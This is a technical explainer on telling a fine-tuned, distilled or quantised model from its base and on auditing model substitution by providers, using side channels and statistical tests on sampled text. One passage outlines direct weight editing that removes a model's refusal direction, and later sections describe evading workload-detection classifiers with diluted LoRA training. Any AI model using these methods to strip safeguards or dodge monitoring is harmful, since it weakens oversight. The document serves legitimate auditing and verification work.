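# Telling a Fine-Tuned or Distilled Model from Its Base Model, and Deciding What Counts as a Substitution

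## How two models can share an architecture and differ

Most people use large language models through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers and returns the answers over the internet. The provider names the model it serves, but customers usually can't check. The model they reach may be a *derivative*, which is a model made from another, its *base model*, by further training, distillation, merging or direct editing of the weights. A derivative can have the same architecture as its base model, with the same number of parts in the same arrangement, and still answer differently.

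This raises the questions of whether, and how reliably, measurements taken while a model runs can distinguish a derivative from its base, and when serving the derivative under the base model's name counts as a substitution. The definition of substitution determines which differences a test must detect and which it must allow.

### From a prompt to the next token

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of models whose weights Meta published in 2024, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. In the version with 8 billion parameters, each token enters as a list of 4,096 numbers, and the lists pass through 32 layers (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Every layer multiplies the lists by matrices (rectangular grids of numbers) in two stages. The attention stage mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones,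 and the feed-forward stage transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and the probabilities add up to one. The serving software typically draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the token after that.

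The numbers in the matrices are the model's *weights*, or parameters, and training sets their values. The *architecture* is the number of layers, the shape of each matrix and the order of operations, and it determines the *parameter count*. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers and represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. A provider that replaced it with the 8-billion version would do far less arithmetic for each token. Replacing one 8-billion model with another of the same architecture changes the weights but not the amount of arithmetic.

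Further training may change a model in ways that are hard to detect from a few answers. Suppose a model is choosing among only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If further training raises the second score to 1.5, the probabilities become 57%, 35% and 8%. The first token is still the most likely, so a customer who saw one answer, or even ten, would have little reason to suspect that the model had changed.

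Two models can also share an architecture without sharing an origin. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, assembled 21 models with the architecture of Llama 2, Meta's earlier family. Twelve were fine-tuned from Llama 2, and other developers trained the remaining nine independently. Cisco, which publishes a tool for tracing the origins of models, notes that configuration files describe an architecture but cannot show whether someone copied the weights or trained them from scratch.

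### Ways of making a derivative

Full fine-tuning is the most direct way to make a different model with the same architecture. Training starts from the base model's weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly to make a set of example answers more probable. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the result as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the original weights and ΔΦ is the accumulated change. ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀, which for OpenAI's GPT-3 meant 175 billion. Developers commonly turn a base model into an assistant this way, as Meta did with the chat version of Llama 2.

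The amount of further training varies enormously. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 1,000 samples with a very small learning rate, and one pass through the data took 42 steps. Continued pretraining, which trains the model on a large new body of ordinary text, can be far more extensive. Zhu and colleagues count 750 billion tokens of further training for Llemma, a mathematics model based on Llama 2, or 37.5% of Llama 2's own training budget. Both procedures can leave the shape of every matrix unchanged. But developers sometimes enlarge the vocabulary during continued pretraining, which enlarges the matrices that embed and score tokens and so changes the architecture.

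Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method. It freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains a correction to it, which it stores as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For an input x the layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx

The attention matrices for queries, keys and values in Llama-2-7B are each 4,096 by 4,096, as the printout in *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) shows, so each holds 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers. Training therefore adjusts one number for every 128 in the original matrix. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to its base before the first training step.

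The product BA is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the same size as W₀. A provider can compute W₀ + BA once, store the sum in place of W₀ and serve the model as usual. Hu and colleagues point out that this adds no delay, and *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes this merging as the ordinary way to prepare a model for deployment. A provider may also keep the adapter separate, which requires some additional computation but lets it apply different adapters to different customers' requests. The merged version is harder for an auditor to detect because it has the same size and shape as the base model.

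Adapters also reduce the storage that derivatives need. Hu and colleagues used adapters of rank 4 on only two kinds of attention matrix, which cut the storage for each version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions then need about 354 gigabytes, including the base model they share, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

Merging combines existing derivatives into a new one. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) describes the simplest form, which takes two LoRA corrections to the same base, multiplies each by a chosen weight and adds both to the original matrix, giving W + w₁ΔW₁ + w₂ΔW₂. This requires no further training. The merged model has the same shape as the two models it combines, but can behave unlike either.

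Direct editing can dispense with training as well. The best-known use is to remove refusals, the replies in which a chat model declines a request. The editor runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records its *activations* (the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer) and subtracts one average from the other. Scaled to unit length, the difference is a direction d that tends to be present when the model refuses. The editor then replaces each matrix W that writes into those lists with

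W′ = W − ddᵀW

which makes the matrix unable to write anything along d. The change to each matrix has a rank of just one, yet a model with this edit will typically answer many requests that its base declined.

These same-sized derivatives take at least as much computation to run as their base models, so saving computation is a poor reason to substitute one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider may instead reroute requests to a less busy variant with different fine-tuning when the requested model is under heavy load. Gao and colleagues note that providers may also fine-tune a model to add functions without telling its users.

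Quantisation also changes a model's weights, but only by rounding them, to save memory while preserving the model's behaviour. Eight billion weights occupy about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 8 gigabytes at 8 bits, and about 4 at 4 bits. The rounding shifts the output probabilities slightly. Fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour and doesn't affect the memory requirement, so quantisation shows mainly in memory use and fine-tuning in behaviour. Cisco nevertheless counts quantised copies as derivatives, and Cai and colleagues count undisclosed quantisation as substitution, though the meaning of that word is disputed.

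### Two things called distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This definition doesn't specify the student's initial weights, which matter a great deal for detection.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by fine-tuning an existing model, which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, lists as Llama-3.1-8B. The company used 800,000 samples produced with its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and fine-tuned several other small open models on the same samples. Training took two to three passes through the samples in batches of 64, or 25,000 to 37,500 steps, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The resulting model resembles DeepSeek-R1 in behaviour and writes out long chains of reasoning, although its weights are an adjusted version of Llama's. It solved 50.4% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics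 competition at the first attempt, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o of that year.

The other models in the series show how loosely people use the word "base". The 70-billion-parameter distil started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. DeepSeek-AI lists the base of the 7-billion distil as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) describes the same distil as a fine-tuned version of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, with 28 layers and lists of 3,584 numbers. Those dimensions fit both accounts, but DeepSeek's own training table is the better authority.

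Distillation can also start with a randomly initialised student, which learns to imitate the base. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), the researchers first trained a model to lose a skill, such as Korean or multiplication and division, and then distilled it into such a student. The two models behaved alike, since the student lacked the skill too, but they differed internally. When the researchers fine-tuned both on the missing material, the original recovered quickly and the student substantially more slowly.

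DeepSeek's procedure thus changes the model's behaviour while keeping its weights close to the base. Distillation into a randomly initialised student produces a model that behaves much like its teacher but has unrelated weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore define two models with different random initialisations as independent, even if one learned from the other's outputs.

### Hypotheses, false alarms and power

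A model's answers are partly random, so two samples from the same model can differ, and an auditor needs a rule for deciding how much difference is too much. Statistical testing provides one, starting from a *null hypothesis*, the assumption being tested. Cai and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the provider is honest, meaning that for every prompt, the endpoint (the network address where the provider answers requests) produces outputs with the same probabilities as the claimed model. The alternative is that for some prompts the probabilities differ.

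Suppose the claimed model answers "yes" to a question half the time, and a derivative does so 60% of the time. An auditor asks an endpoint the question 100 times and flags the endpoint if "yes" comes back at least 59 times. An endpoint serving the claimed model will reach 59 by chance in about 4.4% of audits, which is the test's *false-alarm rate*. The derivative will reach 59 in about 62% of audits, which is the test's *power*, the probability of flagging a real difference. Asking the question 400 times, with a threshold of 217, keeps the false-alarm rate near 5% and raises the power to about 99%.

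Both figures matter once audits become routine. If an auditor runs the 100-question test on 1,000 endpoints and 50 of them serve the derivative, the auditor can expect about 31 correct flags and 42 false ones, so most of the accused providers would be innocent.

Many tests report a *p-value*, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. An auditor who flags every p-value below 0.05 accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that threshold, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models, and it flagged their lightly fine-tuned Llama more than half the time after those first 42 steps. A p-value above the threshold does not establish that the endpoint serves the claimed model, since a test with little power will miss most substitutions.

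Choosing a null hypothesis also means judging what counts as honest. Gao and colleagues test whether the endpoint's distribution exactly matches the reference, so a quantised copy violates their null by definition. An auditor who accepts several numerical precisions as legitimate needs a *composite null*, which covers many distributions, and must keep the false-alarm rate low for each of them.

### Identity and descent

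A customer who pays for Llama-3.1-8B wants to know whether the endpoint is running that model. An *identity test* checks this with the null hypothesis that the served model is the claimed model, so a low p-value is evidence against the provider's claim. Many such tests use only outputs, or outputs and token probabilities. They check whether the outputs are statistically consistent with a reference model's distribution, which is how *DiFR* (2025) describes the two it surveys.

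A developer who suspects that a rival has built on its weights, or a company that wants to know what it has bought, needs a *descent test*, which checks whether one model was made from another rather than whether the two are the same. Cisco mentions the example of Composer 2, which the coding-software company Cursor built partly on the Chinese model Kimi 2.5. In Zhu and colleagues' version of the test, the null hypothesis is that the two sets of weights are independent, so a low p-value is evidence that the models are related, whereas in an identity test it is evidence that they differ.

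The correct answers to the two questions can diverge, as they do for several models that a provider might serve under the name of a base:

| Model actually served | Does it behave as the base does? | Do its weights come from the base? |
|---|---|---|
| The base itself | Yes | Yes |
| A fine-tuned, merged or edited copy | No, though the difference may be slight | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, under the name Llama-3.1-8B | No | Yes |
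| A freshly initialised student that imitates the base | Nearly | No |
| An independent reproduction, such as OpenLLaMA under the name Llama 2 | No | No |

Much of the research on model descent is called *fingerprinting*. An auditor extracts a characteristic signature from a suspect model and compares it with the source model's signature. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) divides the methods into those that need access to the model's internals and those that only send queries and study the replies. With the second kind, auditors take a close match as a sign that one model derives from the other. Signatures in the weights can be very distinctive, but according to the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), they typically weaken under distillation or merging unless the method is designed to handle those changes. Extracting them also requires a copy of the weights, which a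 customer using an endpoint does not have.

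## What timing, memory and power readings reveal

A customer can time an endpoint's answers, and someone with access to the provider's machines can also measure memory use, operation counts and electrical power. None of these measurements requires a copy of the weights or the text of the answers. But they mostly reflect how much work the hardware does, and running a derivative takes almost exactly the same work as running its base if the two have the same tensor shapes (the dimensions of their arrays of numbers).

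### The same operations for any weights

A *dense* model uses all its layers' weights for every token. Each attention stage multiplies the current token's list of numbers by the query, key and value matrices. It then compares the resulting query with the stored keys of earlier tokens and uses those comparisons to mix their stored values. The feed-forward stages and the final scoring step are also mostly matrix multiplications.

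A fine-tuned copy normally runs the same routines in the same order as its base model, because serving software chooses a routine for each multiplication from the matrix shapes, the numerical precision and the type of GPU (the processor that does the arithmetic). Multiplying an m-by-n matrix by a list of n numbers takes mn multiplications and about as many additions, whether an entry is 0.02 or 0.03. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 needs roughly 16 billion operations per token, plus the comparisons with earlier tokens, which increase with the length of the text. The size of a weight doesn't change which of these operations run.

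Memory use follows the same pattern. Besides the weights, the GPU holds the stored keys and values, whose size depends on the architecture and the number of tokens. For a single request, the time needed to read the weights from memory often limits speed. A GPU that reads 2 terabytes a second needs at least 8 milliseconds per token to read the model's 16 gigabytes of 16-bit weights, or 2 milliseconds if the provider has quantised them to 4 bits. Latency and memory use can therefore reveal a smaller or quantised model, but full fine-tuning changes neither.

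### Fingerprints from hardware and timing

Studies of *side channels*, measurable by-products of a computation such as its timing or power draw, largely support this. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys attacks that use timing to infer a network's depth and layer types. *Energon* (2025) reports using GPU power and temperature readings to identify a model's family with over 89% accuracy on average, and architectural settings such as the number of layers with 100% accuracy.

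*PAGE404* (2026) describes a spy program that shares a machine with a language model and measures delays as data moves between memories. A classifier trained on one provider's machine identified which of 20 models was running on another provider's machine with 72% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. *PAGE404* attributes this result to the models' structural characteristics, which a derivative with the same architecture would share with its base.

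Operation counts have the same limit. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compared a GPU's counts of instructions, memory reads and memory writes with a trusted recording of the same programs. Under controlled conditions, it detected up to 100% of attacks, such as buffer overflows that change what a program executes, with a false alarm rate as low as 0%. This kind of check would probably pass a derivative that runs the same routines on the same inputs, because its counts should match the recording.

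*LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), the best-known timing study of language models, measures the gaps between successive tokens. The researchers ran 16 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Phi families on one consumer GPU. They gave every model the same prompts, first on the same machine and then over the internet between Sweden and Qatar. The table gives the mean gap and standard deviation for eight of the models. The internet figures are for gaps between network packets, each of which can carry several tokens.

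| Model | Same machine (ms) | Over the internet (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 2.9 ± 0.4 | 57 ± 101 |
| Phi-3, 3.8B | 4.2 ± 0.8 | 84 ± 134 |
| Phi-3.5, 3.8B | 4.4 ± 1.1 | 88 ± 138 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 6.2 ± 0.6 | 125 ± 187 |
| Mistral, 7B | 6.3 ± 0.6 | 115 ± 187 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 7.0 ± 0.6 | 124 ± 184 |
| Granite 3 mixture-of-experts, 3B | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 131 ± 201 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 9.9 ± 0.7 | 176 ± 306 |

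Larger models were slower than smaller ones in the same family, but architecture also mattered. The 3-billion-parameter Granite model took longer per token than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Hardware mattered more than size or architecture, and mean gaps between tokens rose to 20–140 milliseconds when the models ran on a CPU instead of the GPU.

Over the internet the raw timings overlapped heavily, so the researchers trained a neural network on 36 features of packet timing and size. Most open models had an F1 score above 0.85, a measure that combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of a model's samples that the classifier finds. The researchers also tested ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The weighted F1 score was 0.85 on a different day from training, 0.74 from a different country and 0.71 through a virtual private network.

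Alhazbi and colleagues do not describe any pair in their experiments as a base model and its same-size derivative. The nearest case is Phi-3 and Phi-3.5, two Microsoft models with 3.8 billion parameters each. The classifier confused them with each other, and scores for the Phi models fell to about 0.6–0.7. The classifier always chose from a fixed list of models, so it would have labeled an unlisted derivative as one of the listed models, quite possibly its base.

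Confirming a small timing difference would take a lot of data. Suppose a derivative of Llama 3 8B ran 0.1% slower than its base. Given the spreads in the table, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power would need about 100,000 gaps from each model on the same machine, or about 27 million over the internet, even if successive gaps were independent. A change in temperature, load or software could shift the timing by 0.1% on its own, and collecting more data would not remove that error.

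Timing also depends on the text of the conversation. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or inferred the topic of encrypted chats from packet sizes and timing across 28 models, often with near-perfect classification. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) therefore fixed the prompt when fingerprinting models. It still found differences between models in packet rates and response durations, but could not use the timings to separate token generation from the effects of serving software and packet handling.

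### Where a derivative can change the workload

A provider that leaves a LoRA adapter unmerged adds operations to the base model's. For each of Llama-2-7B's attention matrices, a rank-16 adapter adds about 0.8% more multiplications. Adapting all four matrices in each of the 32 layers adds about 17 million weights, which is 0.25% of the model and 34 megabytes at 16 bits. It also adds 256 small matrix multiplications per token, two for each adapted matrix. An auditor with a full list of the GPU's operations could easily see them, although serving software may combine some. Measured from outside, the extra time is likely to be small. Merging the adapter into the base weights removes the extra operations, memory and time.

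Answer length can have a much larger effect. At 7 milliseconds per token, a 200-token answer takes 1.4 seconds and a 4,000-token answer takes 28 seconds. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B writes long chains of reasoning, so an observer who saw only GPU activity might well notice if it replaced Llama-3.1-8B. But this is a difference in behaviour, which a customer can see directly in the text and a provider can hide from hardware readings by limiting answer length. An auditor comparing the computation itself has to fix the number of tokens, as Alhazbi and colleagues did in one demonstration by telling six models to repeat the same text.

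*Mixture-of-experts* models are an exception to the rule that every token uses all the layers' weights. Each layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them and sends each token to only a few. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, give the routed output for token t as

yₜ = Σ pₜ,ₑ fₑ(xₜ), summed over the selected experts e

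where fₑ is an expert and pₜ,ₑ is its weight in the sum. In their example each token uses 4 of 128 experts. Fine-tuning can change which four, but it leaves the number at four, so the amount of arithmetic for one token stays the same.

The choice of experts affects timing more when a provider processes many requests together. If 64 tokens are each routed to four experts, a layer makes 256 assignments. With the experts spread evenly over eight GPUs, each GPU receives 32 on average. If a change in routing sends 40 to one GPU, that stage could take up to 25% longer while the others wait. But the routing also depends on the prompts. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites attacks that reconstructed users' text from it. An auditor would therefore have to control every request in the batch before attributing a timing change to the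 weights.

*Speculative decoding* probably gives a derivative its largest effect on speed. A small draft model, or another cheap method, proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. It keeps the proposals up to the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own. If the draft proposes k tokens and the main model accepts each with probability a, independently of the others, the average number of tokens from each pass is

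(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

Suppose a provider fine-tunes the main model but keeps the old draft model, which now predicts the main model's output less well. If the draft model proposes four tokens per pass, a fall in the acceptance rate from 80% to 70% reduces the yield from 3.36 tokens per pass to 2.77, so each token takes about 21% longer on average. The provider could restore the speed by training a new draft model, or cause the same slowdown without changing the main model by using a worse draft model.

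Outside observers can see acceptance patterns, but these depend strongly on the prompt. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, reproduces the abstract of a study that used these patterns to identify users' queries. Even with highly random sampling, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6% depending on the decoding method, compared with 2% for random guessing. These figures are for recognising queries and don't give an error rate for telling a derivative from its base.

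### Power and the numbers being multiplied

A GPU's power draw can vary with the values of the weights even when it runs the same sequence of operations. A likely reason is that circuits use energy when bits switch between 0 and 1, and different numbers cause different amounts of switching. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, multiplied pairs of 2,048 by 2,048 matrices on an Nvidia A100 GPU and found that power varied by up to 38% when only the matrices' contents changed. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found variations of up to 67% on the same type of GPU with a different matrix benchmark.

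The large effects came from matrices that don't look much like a trained model's weights, such as those full of zeros, sorted values or repeated values. When Gregersen and colleagues filled the matrices with normally distributed random values and changed only the standard deviation, power use hardly changed. Fine-tuning typically changes each weight slightly and leaves the overall distribution about the same. It mostly alters the last few bits of each number, which are already close to random, so the average amount of switching should barely change.

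Differences between individual GPUs could easily hide an effect that small. Gregersen and colleagues saw power readings shift by up to 10 watts when their virtual machine changed, which is about 3% of the A100's 300-watt limit. An auditor would face the same problem when comparing a model on a provider's GPU with a reference copy on another GPU. The prompt also affects power draw, because each multiplication combines the weights with activations that depend on the text.

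Power can also affect timing. When a GPU reaches its power limit, its firmware lowers the clock speed until consumption falls to the limit. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) approximates the running time in this state as

t ≈ E / P

where E is the total energy that the computation needs and P is the power limit. Weights that cause more switching would then take longer to process. In the A100 experiments, which used matrices small enough to avoid consistent throttling, running times stayed constant to within microseconds.

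Tao and colleagues found a timing effect by accident while comparing two ways of running experts on an Nvidia B300. They had given one method normally distributed weights and the other whatever was in uninitialised memory. In a separate benchmark, a batch of expert multiplications took 31.1 milliseconds with normally distributed weights and 18.9 with zeros, a reduction of 39%. With uniformly distributed random weights, a much milder change than zeros, the batch took 31.7 milliseconds, 2% longer than with the normally distributed ones. The researchers timed five calls for each case in a single run with a fixed order, so the 2% could be noise. They didn't record power or clock speed during the run, so they don't attribute the effect to any single mechanism.

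More detailed physical measurements can sometimes recover the weights themselves. Mohammadi and colleagues' BarraCUDA attack reconstructed the weights of convolutional layers, which are common in image models, from an Nvidia GPU's electromagnetic emissions. Physical emissions can therefore carry enough information to distinguish two sets of weights, but reading them requires a probe close to the chip. An auditor with that much access may find it easier to check the weights or internal activations directly.

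### Recognising training, inference and other work

Governments that want to verify agreements on AI development need to know whether a GPU is training a model or running one. Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether an outside observer could tell which from electrical current alone. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, sampled the current 10 million times a second and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered 25 kinds of non-AI work and 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded during inference and three forms of training.

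Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computation with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. It relied mainly on how the current fluctuated at different frequencies and did not use the current's absolute size. The most distinctive sign of training was the optimiser update, the step that changes the weights. This step depends mainly on memory speed and draws a quieter current than the calculations before it.

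LoRA updates far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, so its optimiser update is shorter and leaves a smaller trace. The classifier still recognised ordinary training, including LoRA, in 94–100% of cases. Detection fell to 30–74% when the researchers deliberately mixed LoRA training with decoy inference, so that the update took up only about 1% of a recording. It rose to 48–88% after the classifier had trained on other evasion methods. Adding a rule to detect a brief, deep dip in the current, with mostly low-frequency content, raised it to at least 98%. The disguise cut training speed by 34–69% relative to full fine-tuning in the four models with reported figures.

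The GPU's built-in sensors can also support this kind of classification. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), whose results Gargiulo and Kulp compare with their own, used power, temperature and similar readings taken once a second. They reported a mean accuracy of 98.2% across twenty families of evasion strategies, but only 42.6% on their hardest case, again diluted LoRA. The operator's software reports these readings and could forge them or replay old ones, which is the main reason for using an external probe.

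Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier recognises the kind of workload a GPU is running, not which weights it is using. It works on unfamiliar models because it uses features that inference shares across models, so it would correctly label both a base model and its fine-tuned copy as inference. The 17 models include no base paired with its own derivative, and the inference recordings cover only prompt processing, not token generation. The LoRA results concern the training of an adapter, which a provider could do on other machines months earlier. The provider could then merge the adapter and serve the derivative without ever running an optimiser update on the GPU that the auditor is watching.

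## Comparing sampled text with a trusted copy

Developers fine-tune a model to change what it writes, so text is more direct evidence of fine-tuning than timing or power. An auditor who has a *reference copy*, a trusted copy of the claimed model, can send the same prompts to it and to the endpoint and compare the answers. If the weights are public, the auditor can download the copy. For a closed model, the auditor can use the developer's own service instead.

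Write P(y | x) for the probability that the reference copy gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) for the endpoint's probability. The null hypothesis of the identity test is that

Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every prompt x and every answer y

The provider and the trusted copy have to use the same decoding settings. The most important is the *temperature*, which divides the token scores before the softmax and so controls how random the answers are. Gao and colleagues compared models at temperature 1 with the same models at 0.5 and 1.5, and their test flagged the difference 97–100% of the time. A provider that ignores the requested temperature can therefore appear to have changed the model.

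### How many answers the best possible test needs

Suppose the auditor knows that the endpoint serves either the claimed model or one particular derivative, and can calculate the probability of any answer under both. The strongest test adds up ln[P(y)/Q(y)] over the answers, where Q is now the derivative's distribution. Answers that the claimed model is more likely to write raise the total, and answers that the derivative is more likely to write lower it. If the endpoint is honest, each answer adds on average

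D = Σ P(y) ln[P(y)/Q(y)], summed over all possible answers y

This is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the two distributions. Its unit is the nat, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

After n honest answers the total will be near nD. A derivative can reach the same total by luck, but with a probability of at most e^(−nD). The reason is that the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a whole set of answers averages one when the derivative wrote them, and a positive quantity that averages one can reach K at most 1/K of the time. Setting e^(−nD) equal to the miss rate, the probability that the derivative passes, gives

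n ≈ ln(1/miss rate) / D

If D is 0.01 nats per answer and the miss rate is 5%, the auditor needs about 300 answers (ln 20 / 0.01).

This calculation sets the pass mark at the honest endpoint's average total, which an honest endpoint would fall short of about half the time. If the auditor lowers the mark until the false-alarm rate is 5%, a test with 300 answers misses the derivative about 21% of the time. For small D the totals are roughly normally distributed, which leads to a fuller formula:

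n ≈ (a + b)² / 2D

Here a and b are the normal distribution's cut-offs for the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. Each is 1.645 when its rate is 5%. When D is 0.01, the best possible test needs about 540 answers to keep both rates at 5%. The simpler formula is best read as a rough minimum.

We can check both formulas on the earlier yes-or-no question, where the claimed model answers "yes" 50% of the time and the derivative 60%. D is about 0.020. The simple formula gives 147 answers and the fuller one gives 265. A direct calculation confirms that 265 is about right.

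Small changes take many answers to detect because D varies with the square of the change. Halving the shift in probabilities cuts D to a quarter and quadruples the number of answers needed. Over a whole answer, D is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so 0.01 nats spread over 50 tokens is 0.0002 nats per token. By comparison, lowering the first token from 67% to 57% in the earlier three-token example contributes 0.025 nats at a single token.

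Practical tests need more answers than either formula suggests. The auditor usually doesn't know which derivative to expect, so there is no Q to put in the ratio, and the test has to look for any difference. Estimating Q from the answers is infeasible because Gao and colleagues count about 5 × 10²⁵⁶ possible combinations for 25 prompts and 50-token answers, and most answers in a sample appear only once. Tests therefore reduce each answer to a simpler summary, which can lower D but never raise it. Honest providers also serve the same model in many legitimate ways, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, so a real audit has to tolerate some differences.

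### Counting matching tokens

Gao and colleagues base their test on the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, which compares the similarity of answers within each sample with their similarity across the two:

MMD = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the endpoint's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

The function that measures similarity is called a *kernel*. Their preferred kernel, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token.

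Suppose each word is one token, and the reference copy answers a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the endpoint answers it with "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two endpoint answers. Pairing each reference answer with each endpoint answer gives four pairs, with 1, 0, 0 and 1 matches, an average of 0.5. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

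To find out whether an MMD of 3 is surprisingly large, the auditor can run a *permutation test*. If both samples came from the same distribution, it wouldn't matter which sample each answer was assigned to. The auditor pools the answers, shuffles them into two new groups and recalculates the MMD, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original.

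Four answers can be split into two pairs in only three ways. The original grouping gives 3, putting the "sat" answers in one pair and the "ran" answers in the other gives 0, and the remaining grouping gives −3. The original grouping gives the highest of the three values, so the p-value is 1/3. This is very weak evidence, even though the samples look quite different. With four answers from each side, there are 35 groupings, and the p-value can be as low as 1/35, or about 0.029.

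The Hamming kernel ignores how tokens go together. Over many answers, the MMD approaches

Σᵢ Σᵥ [P(yᵢ = v) − Q(yᵢ = v)]²

which adds up, for every position i and every token v, the squared difference between the two models' probabilities of writing v at i. A model that answers "yes yes" half the time and "no no" half the time would have an MMD of zero from one that alternates between "yes no" and "no yes". Gao and colleagues tested other kernels that can in principle detect every difference, but in small samples the Hamming kernel usually had more power.

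### What the matching test detects

The test's median power of 77.4% comes from a specific setting. Each audit used 25 prompts, which asked the model to continue short passages from Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French and Russian. The researchers drew an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 in all, with up to 50 tokens each at temperature 1 and a 5% false-alarm rate. The altered models were quantised or watermarked copies of five Llama and Mistral models. (Watermarking adjusts the token probabilities so that the provider can later recognise its own text.)

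The test's power varied widely around the median. In this setting, it always detected a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B but detected the 8-bit copy only 8% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. It detected the 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B 12% of the time. Cai and colleagues also found power below 20% against 8-bit copies of smaller models.

Detection also depends heavily on the prompts. In one comparison, Gao and colleagues' test detected an 8-bit copy 11% of the time with English passages and 100% of the time with French or Spanish ones. The model and the number of answers were the same, so D was evidently much larger for the French and Spanish prompts. An auditor can't tell beforehand which prompts an unknown derivative will answer differently, so a varied set is safer.

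Gao and colleagues lightly fine-tuned Llama 3 in two ways, once on additional Wikipedia passages like those in the test and once on programming exercises. The test flagged both models more than half the time after 42 training steps, although its power rose sooner with the Wikipedia data. Training on code therefore changed how the model continued encyclopedia articles, so an auditor may be able to detect a fine-tuned model without guessing what the provider trained it on.

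A test with just over 50% power misses nearly half of such derivatives in a single audit. The model's true divergence D was probably more than about 0.005 nats per answer, because by the fuller formula even the best possible test needs a D of that size to reach 50% power with 250 answers.

Gao and colleagues also compared whole models, including successive Llama releases with the same number of parameters. Here they matched characters instead of tokens, because models with different vocabularies split text differently. Matching characters made the test less powerful. The table shows the test's power with 250 answers of up to about 1,000 characters.

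| Claimed model | Model actually served | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3 70B | 89% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 53% |

A large difference in size did not always make two models easier to tell apart. The test almost always distinguished the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3, but it had no more power against the same swap within Llama 3.1 than against swaps between models of the same size. Hardware readings, by contrast, easily reveal a model's size but hardly reflect its training. The test had 100% power against every swap between families, such as Mistral for Llama. The same-size pairs are separate releases, though, and Meta changed much more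 between them than a light fine-tune would.

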